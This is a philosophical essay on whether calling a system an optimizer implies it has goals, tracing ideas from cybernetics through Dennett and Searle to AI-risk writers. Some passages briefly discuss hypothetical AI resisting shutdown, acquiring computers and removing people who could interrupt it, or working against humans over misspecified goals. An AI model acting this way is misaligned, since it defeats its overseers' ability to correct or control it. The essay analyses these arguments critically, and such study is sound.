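# Does Calling a System an Optimizer Presuppose That It Has Goals?

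## The question, and what "optimizer" and "goal-directed" can mean

In mathematics and computing, an optimizer is a program that looks for the option with the highest score under some rule, for example the shortest delivery route or the cheapest diet that meets certain requirements. In the 2000s, writers on the risks of artificial intelligence began using the word more broadly, for anything that reliably pushes the world towards certain outcomes. They hoped to discuss very powerful machines without first settling whether such machines have minds. Critics have replied that an optimizer must be optimizing *for* something, which sounds a lot like having a goal.

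When people say that a chess program is optimizing for checkmate, they can mean several things. They may mean that the program uses a rule to score positions and picks moves that lead to high scores. They may mean that its engineers tried many versions and kept the ones that won, or only that it beats nearly everyone, whatever they play. Or they may mean that the program is trying to win, as a person might, and would turn to other means if moves on the board were not enough. The first three can all be true of a program that has nothing in it corresponding to trying to win.

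An old thermostat is simpler still. A strip made of two metals bends as the room cools, closes a circuit and turns on the heater. It is natural to say that the thermostat "is optimizing for 20 degrees", and this is partly right, because if someone opens a window, the heater runs longer and the room tends to return to 20. But no part of the device ranks one temperature above another. I will call the outcomes that people describe a system as moving towards its *target*, whether or not the system represents them. The thermostat's target is a room at about 20 degrees.

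Three questions get confused here. Does calling something an optimizer entail that it has a goal? Is the target a fact about the system, or is it observer-relative, meaning that it depends on somebody's interests, knowledge or choice of description? And do the arguments that advanced AI would be dangerous require a stronger kind of goal than the word "optimizer" implies? Answering one of these need not settle the others. Someone could believe that a thermostat's target is as real as its weight without thinking that thermostats are dangerous. It is also consistent to treat all goals, including human ones, as useful descriptions and still worry a great deal about a machine that fits such a description. The view that goals are useful descriptions often starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent.

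### The weak sense and the strong sense

Much of the disagreement about whether optimizers have goals comes from two uses of "goal-directed". In the weak sense, a system is goal-directed if it tends to reach a target despite disturbances. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* gives a careful version of this idea, in which a physical process moves predictably towards a small set of configurations from a broad range of starting points, even when something perturbs it. A system can meet this definition without having beliefs or plans, as a thermostat does.

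In the strong sense, a system is goal-directed if it has a consistent, lasting target that guides its choice of means across different situations. The thermostat is not goal-directed in this sense. Its only means of warming the room is the heater, and the bending strip determines when to switch it on. If the heater breaks, the thermostat does not switch to another way of warming the room.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, described a range of machines that runs from one sense to the other. The first is a thermostat, the next has a better algorithm, and the one after that also controls the windows. The last upgrades the house, pays for research, influences the local culture and builds a mining empire, all to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The target stays the same throughout, while the range of means grows and the system uses them more consistently.

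Grace calls machines that push towards an outcome without being full maximizers "pseudo-agents". She mainly argues that a system that tends to bring about an outcome in many circumstances will not necessarily take every effective opportunity to do so. Her example is a robot that runs on a huge list of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". With enough well-chosen rules it could tidy a house dependably, but we would have no reason to expect it to find strange new routes to a tidy house, or to keep tidying in a building its rules did not cover. She adds that perfect maximization is computationally intractable, so every physical system, people included, is a pseudo-agent at best. The strong sense therefore comes in degrees, perhaps along more than one dimension, since a system might evaluate its options consistently without tending to make itself more consistent.

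In the weak sense, an optimizer that acts on its surroundings has a goal almost by definition, and so does a thermostat. In the strong sense, an optimizer need not have a goal, as the thermostat shows. The difference matters because the arguments about danger rely on particular features of the strong sense. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah describes what he calls the Misspecified Goal Argument, according to which very intelligent systems will make long-term plans to achieve their goals and will work against us if those goals are even slightly wrong. A thermostat can't make long-term plans. Grace makes the same point about time with the example of a chess player who cares most about winning the current timed game. That player has no reason to use time on the clock to gather resources to invest in better chess. Similarly, a machine could be superb at reaching checkmate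 without giving anyone reason to expect it to seize a data centre.

Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents, acknowledges in *Defining optimization* that no formal definition of an optimizing system is generally accepted and that people in the field tend to feel they know one when they see it. Dovetail's *Optimization* calls a system optimizing if its states move up a given ordering, so a ball rolling into a valley counts. Dovetail treats agents as the special and more dangerous case because, unlike the ball, they are "trying" (Dovetail's quotation marks) to make the change.

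### Solving a problem and pushing on the world

The word "optimizer" is also ambiguous. In *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019), Joar Skalse distinguished a program that solves an optimization problem from a system that optimizes its environment.

A satisfiability solver, or SAT solver, is a program that takes a logical formula and looks for a way of making the whole formula true. Given "A or B", "not-A or C" and "not-B or not-C", one answer is to make A and C true and B false. Three variables allow only eight combinations, which anyone can check by hand, but searching with thousands of variables takes ingenuity. However good the solver gets, its output is a list of trues and falses. Skalse makes the same observation about a linear program solver, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear function under linear constraints. If one were connected to a simulated world, there would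 be no reason to expect its output to push that world in any particular direction, unless the connection were unusually clever.

The reverse case is a simple reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns from rewards. The tabular kind keeps a table with a number for each action in each situation, adjusts the numbers as rewards arrive, and takes the action with the largest number. After enough practice it steers its environment reliably, though by Skalse's account it runs no internal optimization algorithm. (Picking the largest number in a row is a search of a sort, but a very short one.)

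Skalse complained that arguments about AI conflate the two kinds of optimizer. His main example was a passage in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that imagines a software tool so sophisticated that it plans its own search for an answer. The plan might begin with acquiring more computers and removing anyone who could interrupt. Skalse granted that such a tool would be a very strong problem-solver, but he found no argument that this would make it select its outputs for their effect on the world.

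One commenter on Skalse's post rejected the division, arguing that a real solver is a physical computer, that running it rearranges matter, and that every problem-solver is therefore already optimizing its surroundings. Skalse had anticipated this by comparing a machine that solves very large linear programs very quickly with one that solves linear programs and also tries to stop people from turning it off. The first might be the better solver, so the difference between them is not one of power. Another commenter added that any computer changes its environment by running, and that what matters is whether it systematically brings about a certain state. That seems right, and it answers the claim that every problem-solver optimizes its surroundings.

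A stronger objection came from a commenter who agreed that a problem-solver will not generally rewrite itself into something that steers the world, but argued that a training procedure can rewrite it from outside. Gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network's parameters little by little to reduce its errors, could produce an internal problem-solver early in training and a system that steers its environment later. If so, Skalse's distinction holds at any given moment but offers little assurance about what a system will become.

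Participants in the same discussion debated whether a SAT solver has even an implied goal. One commenter saw a goal in gradient descent, which reduces an error, but not in finding values that satisfy a formula. Skalse replied that many SAT solvers do optimize, for instance by looking for the assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. A solver that guessed at random until a guess satisfied the formula would not score its guesses this way, yet both programs would return correct answers to the same formulas. Whether a program uses such a score depends on how it was written, and can't be determined from the correctness of its answers.

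Another participant imagined someone encoding how the whole world works in a formula, then using an extremely powerful solver to find the actions that would achieve some outcome. The result would look much more like a system that optimizes its environment, though the solver would be running the same algorithm as before. Whoever wrote the formula would have specified the outcome in it, and somebody would still have to carry out the plan.

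Skalse proposed reserving "goal-directed", or "consequentialist", for systems that optimize their environment. His own examples show that the term would still be ambiguous between the weak and strong senses. Calling the tabular agent goal-directed requires only the weak sense, since it steers the one environment it has practised in. The machine that resists being turned off so that it can go on solving linear programs is using a new means to protect its target, which is a step towards the strong sense.

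### A utility function for any behaviour

Whether a target belongs to the system or to the observer depends partly on a small piece of mathematics that uses two more terms. An *objective function* is a rule that scores outcomes, with higher scores counting as better. Flint gives the example of a nail factory, which one might score by its output of nails relative to the cost of its inputs. The rule may exist only in the owner's accounts. A *utility function* also assigns a number to each outcome, or to each whole history of events, but people attribute it to an agent and describe the agent as maximizing it on average. That is, for each action, the agent weights the utility of each possible result by its probability, adds these up, and takes the action with the largest total. The redescription argument shows that the existence of a rule under which a system's behaviour scores highest is little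 evidence that the system has that rule as its utility function.

Imagine a robot that can only twitch, left or right, once per step. Over four steps there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible histories. Suppose the robot twitches left, right, left, right. Now define a utility function *U* over histories:

*U*(*h*) = 1 if *h* is left-right-left-right, and *U*(*h*) = 0 if *h* is any of the other 15.

The robot maximized *U*, because it produced the only history to which *U* assigns its highest value, 1. If it had twitched left four times, it would have maximized a different function, one that assigns 1 only to left-left-left-left. There are 16 such functions, one for each possible history, so the robot was certain to maximize one of them whatever it did.

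The claim that the robot maximizes some utility function over histories is certain to be true, but it predicts nothing because it rules out none of the 16 histories. Even after the robot twitches left, right, left, two of the functions still fit: one assigns 1 to the history that ends in another right, and the other assigns 1 to the history that ends in a left. An observer learns which one the robot was "maximizing" only by watching the fourth twitch, when there is nothing left to predict. Someone who named the correct function in advance would have made a real prediction. But picking one function out of 16 takes exactly as much information as picking one history out of 16, namely four yes-or-no answers, so naming the function is just another way of writing down the history.

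More ordinary claims about the robot's target do exclude things:

| Claim about the robot | Histories it allows, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It maximizes some utility function over histories | 16 |
| It aims to finish where it started | 6 |
| It aims never to twitch the same way twice running | 2 |
| It aims to finish as far left as possible | 1 |

The construction still works if we also know what the robot *would* do in situations that never arose. A full policy specifies what the robot will do after every possible sequence of earlier twitches, including sequences it never makes. Over four steps there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 choices to specify, and so 2^15 = 32,768 policies. For each policy, we can write a function that assigns 1 to every step where the robot follows it and 0 to every other step. Shah uses this form of the construction in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*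 to argue against inferring dangerous goals from consistent choice.

The step-by-step version can fail when a run may end early. If the prescribed twitch would break the robot, the robot could collect more total reward by deviating once and surviving to earn rewards for later steps. Making the entire reward depend on the whole history avoids this problem.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike and colleagues (2018) had already used a whole-history version to argue that a reward function for good behaviour must exist. They let *H* be the set of all histories in which an AI system behaves as its users intend, and considered a reward function that gives a reward if and only if the system's history belongs to *H*. If *H* is not empty, the best policy under that function always produces a history in *H*. They then asked whether a learned model could represent such a function,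 or learn it from a reasonable amount of data. Their caution was justified, because the proof works for any non-empty set of histories, including bad ones. If *H* contains only one history, the function is the twitching robot's.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, applies the same construction to every object in the universe, not just robots, because each object perfectly maximizes the function that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour and 0 to any others. The reply accepts that being *describable* as a maximizer therefore means nothing, but defends a narrower claim that if treating a system as a maximizer is a good idea for you, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to you. The description then means something, but it depends on who is doing the predicting.

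Dovetail doesn't consider the trivial targets a serious threat to a definition of optimization, but expects a good definition to explain what is wrong with them. The table gives part of the explanation, since a proposed target is uninformative unless it excludes some behaviour. It also shows that excluding some behaviour is not enough, because left-right-left-right fits both a robot that aims to finish where it started and one that aims never to twitch the same way twice in a row. Shoving the robot two places to the left after its second twitch might distinguish the two aims. The first robot would then have to twitch right twice to finish where it started, while the second would still twitch left, then right.

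## Purpose read from behaviour, from cybernetics to Dennett, 1943 to 1992

We can look for a system's target without asking what it thinks by pushing it and watching where it goes. Scientists wanted such a method well before they had robots to test. Teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, had a bad reputation because it seemed to make a later event the cause of an earlier one. In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to rescue the concept of purpose by defining it in terms of behaviour.

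Wiener and Bigelow spent part of the war trying to build a device that would use tracking data to predict where an aircraft would be when an anti-aircraft shell arrived. The device was not a success, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of systems that reduce the gap between how things are and some other state.

### Negative feedback

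In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) divided behaviour into successively narrower classes. They defined behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings. It is active if the object supplies the energy, so a thrown stone behaves only passively. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event, as when a torpedo meets a ship. Purposeful behaviour is teleological if negative feedback controls it.

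With negative feedback, the remaining error determines what the object does next. Imagine a torpedo heading 8 degrees to one side of a ship. If each correction turns it by half the error, the error falls to 4 degrees, then 2, then 1. If each correction is two and a half times the error, the torpedo swings to 12 degrees off on the other side, then 18 on the first side, then 27 on the other, and misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that chases a moving light and overshoots like this. They compared its motion with that of patients who have a disorder of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control this sort of feedback, so the definition had at least led to a hypothesis about the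 brain.

They added that some feedback systems also predict. An amoeba just follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is about to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires more prediction, because the thrower has to anticipate the paths of both the stone and the target.

The trouble with the words "may be interpreted" is that they don't specify who does the interpreting. Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded that their definition of purposeful behaviour was "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but thought the concept too useful to drop. They pointed out that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact. Someone who decides to drink a glass of water selects that purpose, and the muscles follow without separate instructions. They also denied that every machine is purposeful. Engineers design a roulette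 wheel to be purposeless, and a clock's maker had a purpose, but the clock itself does not work towards any particular final condition. But they called a torpedo that seeks its target intrinsically purposeful.

Their classification is not quite consistent about feedback. They divided purposeful behaviour into kinds with and without it, but also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require it. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for its eyes to correct the movement, so the strike is purposeful without feedback under the first statement and not purposeful under the second. Even in their final definition of teleological behaviour, the error is measured from "the final state interpreted as the purpose". Feedback is a fact about how a system works, but under this definition an observer still has to say which state the system is correcting towards.

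Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, objected that the definitions were too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950), he observed that a perfectly static object would count as behaving if the objects around it moved, and that Rosenblueth and colleagues had never defined "correlation". In ordinary usage, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation, which rules out very little. Suppose a clock's spring fails exactly at midnight. The clock has supplied its own energy and has ended in a definite correlation with another event, so it seems to qualify as purposeful, although clocks were supposed to be the standard example of machines that are not. Requiring negative feedback would exclude this clock, since the time left until midnight has no effect on the spring, but then the definition of purpose would add nothing to the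 feedback requirement.

The October 1950 issue of Philosophy of Science printed Taylor's comments, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and a rejoinder. Rosenblueth and Wiener imagined a car following a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls steered it instead of a driver. They also complained that Taylor had not given his own account of purpose. Taylor accepted the complaint but denied that it weakened his criticisms. He was right, because he could show that their definition counts the clock as purposeful without offering a definition of his own.

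### Varied starts and disturbances

An observer learns little about a system's target from a single run. A torpedo that hits a ship may just have been well aimed, so it is more informative to watch what the torpedo does when the ship turns. Over the next decade or so, several philosophers and biologists built this idea into their definitions.

Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), examined how responses match circumstances. An automatic gun tracking an aircraft, for example, swings left if the aircraft goes left and right if it goes right. It hits the aircraft in both cases, but would miss if it swung the other way. Sommerhoff called this kind of match "directive correlation", meaning that if the circumstances had been different, the response would have differed in the way needed to bring about the same outcome. Richard Braithwaite, in *Scientific Explanation* (1953), considered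 the set of surrounding conditions under which a system would reach a given goal. He called the behaviour "plastic" if the set contained more than one condition, and more plastic the larger the set.

Ernest Nagel gave the best-known version. As Mark Bedau reports in *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992), Nagel called behaviour plastic with respect to a state if the system can reach that state by different paths or from different starting positions, and persistent if the system can, within limits, adjust to changes that could keep it from the state. The standard example is the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. When the animal drinks or sweats, the kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, the muscles change how fast they release water into it, and the concentration returns to normal.

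But a marble in a bowl is also plastic and persistent. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the side, and it comes back if someone flicks it. Nagel admitted that if such systems counted, the term "goal-directed" would apply to nearly every process and would be superfluous. He therefore added a condition of independence, which he had to refine under criticism. In a pendulum, the laws of nature fix the restoring force once we know how far the bob has swung. In a steam engine, by contrast, the speed is regulated by a governor, a pair of spinning arms. When the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, so the two match only because of how an engineer has connected them. Nagel thought that a goal-directed system itself brings about the balance between disturbance and correction.

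Bedau replied that the structure of the marble's system also helps to produce its balance, since the marble no longer returns if you smash the bowl. He tried other ways of tightening the condition, and each time found a pendulum that met it without having a goal. A pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it has two independent forces that restore it to its state. If the definition requires a complicated causal route from disturbance to correction, one pendulum can be hung from another on a rubber string whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

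All of these counterexamples rely on the intuition that pendulums don't have goals. Someone who uses "goal-directed" only in the weak sense can accept that the marble is goal-directed, but the term is then of very little use for distinguishing one such system from another.

Another reply is that goal-directedness depends partly on the observer, so that a plastic and persistent system has a goal only relative to someone's interest in it. Bedau thought this implausible because it implies that no system was goal-directed before there were people, and that undiscovered organisms have no goals until somebody takes an interest in them. Interest also isn't sufficient, since caring a great deal about whether the marble returns to the bottom of the bowl doesn't give the marble a goal.

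Bedau's own explanation was that the marble has no goal because its behaviour is not good for anything. If the marble and bowl were inside an animal, as an organ that helps it keep its balance, the same movements would be part of a goal-directed system. Bedau did not think this made goals a matter of opinion, because water is good for a plant whether or not anyone cares about the plant. The proposal fits organs and instruments well. But a thermostat in an abandoned house still seems to have a target, even though it benefits nobody, because it would run the heater for longer if a window blew open.

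### The cat at the empty mousehole

Israel Scheffler's *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959) raised two other difficulties. One is that the object of a search may not exist. A cat might crouch at a mousehole, unaware that the mouse died last week. Most people would say that the cat is waiting for a mouse. On the definition of Rosenblueth and colleagues, however, its goal would be a final correlation with a mouse that isn't there, and no signals from that mouse can guide the cat. Varying the cat's starting position doesn't help, because it catches nothing wherever it starts.

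The natural repair is to say that the cat *would* catch a mouse if there were one, but this raises Scheffler's other difficulty, that the same behaviour can fit several goals at once. Suppose that the cat's owner sometimes leaves a bowl of cream beside the mousehole. From many starting points, and despite various obstacles, the cat reaches a spot where it would catch a mouse if one came out and would drink cream if the owner brought some. Plasticity and persistence therefore hold for both outcomes. We still want to be able to say that today the cat is waiting for the mouse, even if it would also welcome the cream.

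Ordinary speakers handle both cases easily by saying that the cat *believes* there is a mouse in the hole and *wants* to catch it. A belief can be about something that isn't there, and a desire for a mouse is not a desire for cream. Rosenblueth and colleagues had hoped to avoid these mental words when they defined purpose by behaviour.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Daniel Dennett (1971) considered systems whose behaviour people can sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, without first finding those beliefs and desires inside the system. Philosophers use "intentional" to mean "about something", as a belief about a chess piece is, rather than "deliberate". Dennett's main example was a chess-playing computer, and he described three strategies for predicting its next move.

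Someone who knows how the programmers designed the machine can take the *design stance* and work out its reply from the program. They need not look inside the case, but they must assume that the machine will work as designed. Someone who takes the *physical stance* doesn't assume this, and instead predicts the reply from the machine's actual physical state and the laws of nature. In principle this would work for every move, but the calculation is far too long to carry out, and people mostly take the physical stance when something has broken. *Intentional systems* (Coyne, 2023) gives the example of wet matches, whose failure to light has a good physical explanation.

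Even the designers of a strong chess program cannot predict each move from its design, because the program is too complicated. An opponent does better to take the *intentional stance*, which means asking what a rational player who knew the rules and the position, and wanted to win, would do next. This method works only if the computer is running properly and its program is good enough to find sensible moves. If the computer gives away its queen for nothing, the opponent may look for a flaw in the program and, if there isn't one, for a hardware fault.

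Dennett concluded that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict its behaviour. One person can treat a computer as a cunning opponent, while another who has to carry it upstairs treats it as an awkward load. He recalled in Philosophy Now that when he presented the first version of this idea at a seminar, all but one of his colleagues there criticised him sharply.

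In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett described the intentional stance as a procedure. An observer decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, then works out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what desires it ought to have. Finally, the observer predicts that it will act to satisfy those desires given those beliefs. An observer who applies this to the cat attributes to it a desire for mice and a false belief about the hole. The observer can also test whether the cat wants a mouse or cream, because a cat waiting for a mouse should prick up its ears at a scratching sound in the wall, whereas a cat waiting for cream should do so when the refrigerator opens.

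In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasted two views of such descriptions. On one, having a particular belief is like having a particular virus, an objective internal matter about which observers make educated guesses. On the other, it is more like having style or talent. Dennett drew on both, holding that belief is objective but that an observer can detect it only by adopting the intentional stance and confirm it only by the stance's success.

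Dennett then raised the awkward case of a lectern in a lecture hall. We could describe the lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants only to stay there. An agent with that belief and desire would stay where it was, and the lectern does, so the description has always predicted its behaviour correctly.

Dennett replied that ascribing beliefs and desires to the lectern gives us no predictive power we did not already have. We knew that the lectern, like other heavy furniture, would stay put, and we chose the beliefs and desires to fit, much as one can always find a utility function for the twitching robot. With people, animals and chess computers, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what they will do, and the predictions could turn out to be wrong.

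The reply works for the lectern but less clearly for the thermostat. In the *Philosophy Now* piece Dennett said that one can take the intentional stance towards a thermostat, since it "wants" a certain temperature and keeps updating its "belief" about the current one. Talking this way adds nothing for a heating engineer who understands the metal strip, but it tells a tenant who has never seen inside the device much that is useful, such as that opening a window will make the heater run. So the stance's predictive advantage over simpler stances seems to depend on how much the predictor knows.

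Dennett took this thought to its limit by imagining Martians who know so much physics that they can predict every human movement without using the concepts of belief and desire, and asking whether people would have no beliefs from their point of view. He imagined a Martian and an Earthling competing to predict what will happen after a telephone call. A husband tells his wife that he is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction after an immense calculation, and can't see how the Earthling managed it, since the husband could have taken any of several roads, been held up at a light or bought the wine at another shop. Dennett argued that the patterns we describe in terms of beliefs and desires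 persist through physical variations that might as well be random. The Martian can calculate every road and traffic light and still miss that the outcome would have been much the same if they had been different.

### Patterns that shorten a description

That argument assumes that the patterns are real. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) offered a test. He printed six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots, using a rule that alternates ten black dots with ten white ones to produce five black bars. He then added different amounts of random noise. The bars are obvious in the cleanest frame and invisible in the noisiest.

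One could send a frame exactly by listing each of its 900 dots as black or white. This list, the "bit map", takes 900 bits. One could also state the rule and then list the exceptions, in which case the description length is the total number of bits for both. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

Some arithmetic shows how the pattern fades. Ten bits are enough to give the position of any dot, because 2^10 = 1,024. An ideal code does better than a list of positions. If each dot breaks the rule independently with probability *p*, the exceptions need on average about 900 × *H*(*p*) bits, where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). Leaving aside the few bits needed to state the rule:

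| Dots that break the rule | Bits to list their positions | Bits with an ideal code |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (1%) | 90 | about 73 |
| 90 (10%) | 900 | about 422 |
| 225 (25%) | 2,250 | about 730 |
| 450 (50%) | 4,500 | 900 |

When a quarter of the dots are wrong, a simple list of exceptions is far longer than the bit map, but a better code still saves 170 bits. The pattern is therefore real by Dennett's test, even though listing the exceptions doesn't compress it. When half the dots are wrong, no compression is possible, and mentioning the bars only makes the message longer.

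Dennett required the code to be general, so one cannot cheat by calling the six frames A to F and sending a single letter. A code that gives a separate name to every possible frame of 900 dots needs names 900 bits long. This requirement rules out the kind of trick that worked for the lectern, where someone looks at the behaviour first and then makes up a description to match.

Dennett used the Game of Life to connect patterns of dots with beliefs. In the game, each square of a grid is on or off, and a simple rule updates them all at once. A square with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a square with exactly three is on at the next step, and all the rest are off. Small clusters called gliders drift across the grid, and in principle one could build a computer out of them. Dennett imagined such a computer playing chess against itself. A self-reproducing version of the computer would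 need about 10 trillion squares, which would fill a screen about three kilometres across if each square were a millimetre wide.

In this world the physical stance never fails, because the rule determines everything and the whole grid is visible. Yet someone who realizes that the dots form a chess-playing computer can predict its next move by working out which move is best, instead of updating trillions of squares through a few hundred thousand generations. The prediction could be wrong, since stray debris might wreck the machine or the program might play badly. But it takes vastly less computation, even for someone who knows the physics completely.

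So far this sounds like realism, but unlike a plain realist, Dennett allowed that two observers could find different real patterns in the same data. Suppose that Jones uses a simple pattern and tolerates a lot of noise, while Brown finds order in some of that noise and uses a more complicated pattern. If they bet on the next dot and set their odds sensibly, both can get rich. Brown makes fewer mistakes, but Jones spends less effort on each bet and can place more of them. The choice between their patterns depends on how much they lose through errors and how much effort calculation takes, which the dots don't determine.

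Dennett then applied this to people. Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella differently, and their predictions about her usually agree but sometimes differ. Suppose they each make 100 yes-or-no predictions. They agree on 80 and are right about 72 of those. On each of the other 20, one of them must be right, and each is right 10 times. Both finish with 82 correct answers, well above the 50 expected from tossing a coin. If there is also no pattern in who is right when they disagree, neither can use the results to improve.

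In one possible disagreement, Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself, Jones predicts that she won't, and she does. Dennett said that this need not show that Brown understood her better, because Jones can count it as one of his expected errors, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. In the last moments before the act, the evidence would come to favour Brown's prediction, but detecting this any earlier would take design-stance or physical-stance detail that both men had agreed to ignore. Dennett concluded that there could be two good interpretations of Ella and no deeper fact about which of them gives her real beliefs.

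Even on this view, some interpretations are wrong, and one can often tell by the far-fetched claims used to defend them, such as that Ella thought the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil. Dennett also compared the intentional stance with astrology. Astrologers have an elaborate system of patterns too, but nobody has ever got rich by betting on them, "only by selling the patterns to others".

Dennett also did not accept the realism of Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs are real only if neuroscientists could in principle find matching structures in the brain, written in a language of thought. Dennett thought that selection could produce orderly behaviour without any internal representation of the rule it follows. A bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics, though nobody would expect to find them written in the wing.

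The weakest part of the argument is that Ella is imaginary. Dennett claimed only that a lasting tie between two interpretations is possible, and he did not produce a real person for whom two different interpretations do equally well over the long run. Such ties may be rare or short-lived. How realist the test is also remains open to dispute. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) describes Dennett's commitment to realism as unclear and proposes a stricter criterion, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as containing a given pattern.

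### Searle's distinction

John Searle disagreed with Dennett's starting point. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he distinguished intrinsic features of the world, such as mass, from observer-relative ones, such as being a bathtub. A mountain would have mass even if there were no people, but a lump of enamelled iron is a bathtub only because people make, use or regard such things as bathtubs.

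Searle applied the distinction to the mind by comparing different ways of talking about thirst. A thirsty man's desire for water is intrinsic, meaning that it does not depend on anyone's interpretation. A French sentence meaning "I am very thirsty" is about thirst only because French speakers use it that way. When a gardener calls the lawn thirsty, he means only that the grass behaves *as if* it wanted water. Searle warned that anyone who ignores the difference between real and as-if intentionality will end up crediting everything with a mind, including water that "tries" to reach the bottom of a hill. Dennett's reply about the lectern also applies to the water, since gravity and the shape of the hill are enough to predict its course.

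Searle classed computation as observer-relative. No voltage is intrinsically a 0 or a 1, so somebody has to assign the labels. He said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word-processing program, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He treated functions similarly. The heart's pumping of blood is an intrinsic fact, but calling pumping its *function* assumes that survival matters. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) he remarked that if we thought the most important thing was to glorify God with thumping noises, thumping would be the heart's function. Bedau also connected goals with value, but he took a plant's interests to be its own, whereas Searle thought the value comes from observers.

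Searle's wall is less of a problem for Dennett than it looks. To interpret its molecules as running WordStar, one would have to choose the labels moment by moment, after working out from the program what each state ought to mean. The list of labels would be at least as long as the record of what the program did, so the interpretation compresses nothing. The stricter criterion in *Really Real Patterns* also counts against this interpretation, because it requires that a short program be able to interpret a well-instantiated pattern. Still, Dennett granted part of Searle's point. In a footnote to *Real Patterns* he recalled his example of two people who agree exactly on what a machine will do but disagree about which program it is running, and therefore about which of its actions are errors. He thought the question of which program it is really running has no answer.

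Dennett replied mainly by denying that human beings have intrinsic intentionality either. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), written before Searle's book but against the same idea, he described a vending machine that accepts American quarters. Its owners move it to Panama, where it works equally well with a local coin of the same size and weight. Accepting the Panamanian coin would have been a mistake in the United States, whereas in Panama the mistake is accepting a quarter, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Most people readily accept that the machine's states mean whatever its users need them to mean.

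Dennett then asked the reader to imagine trying to survive for several centuries by hibernating inside a robot that has to find its own energy and avoid danger. The robot might form plans its designer never thought of, but on Searle's view its goals would still only be derived from the sleeper's. Dennett replied that people are much like the robot, because natural selection built human bodies to carry genes into the future, so if the robot's goals are derived, human goals are too. And if human goals are still real enough, he saw no reason to deny that the robot's could be.

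A defender of Searle can answer that natural selection doesn't want anything, so there are no prior goals from which ours could derive. Dennett's view also risks a regress. If the cat has a goal only because someone interprets it that way, the interpreter must have beliefs about the cat, and if those beliefs also depend on interpretation, they require another interpreter, and so on. The test in *Real Patterns* offers Dennett a way to stop the regress. A shorter description of the data can exist even if nobody has thought of it, so the cat's pattern and the interpreter's would exist without anyone interpreting them. This helps less with Ella, where two patterns are equally real and Dennett left the choice between them to the observer's practical interests. If those interests are also open to rival interpretations, it is hard to see what settles the choice.

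## "Optimization process" as a substitute for "mind", 2004 to 2012

People who warn about dangerous machines would rather not have to settle the dispute between Searle and Dennett first. If the warning is about a machine *mind*, a sceptic can reply that machines don't have minds, and the discussion moves on to consciousness. In the early 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about AI risk at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), adopted the phrase "optimization process", which gives the sceptic less to object to.

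### From "mind" to "superoptimizer"

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky wrote that the field of artificial intelligence aims to create a human-equivalent or transhuman mind, and asked whether that mind would be benevolent or malevolent. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humankind would want if people knew more and thought faster. It opened with a "misleading terminology alert", in which he said he would keep writing "Artificial Intelligence" and "superintelligence" but thought "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" was more accurate. He used the new term again later, writing that a Really Powerful Optimization Process is not a god.

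The new phrase also covers things nobody would call a mind, such as natural selection. On SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence, a message on Darwinian dynamics replied to someone who had described how natural selection works and then called intelligence "a vastly faster optimization process". *What is the Singularity Summit?*, a conference introduction, divides history into eras of optimization processes: natural selection came first, thought second, and whatever thought designs will come third.

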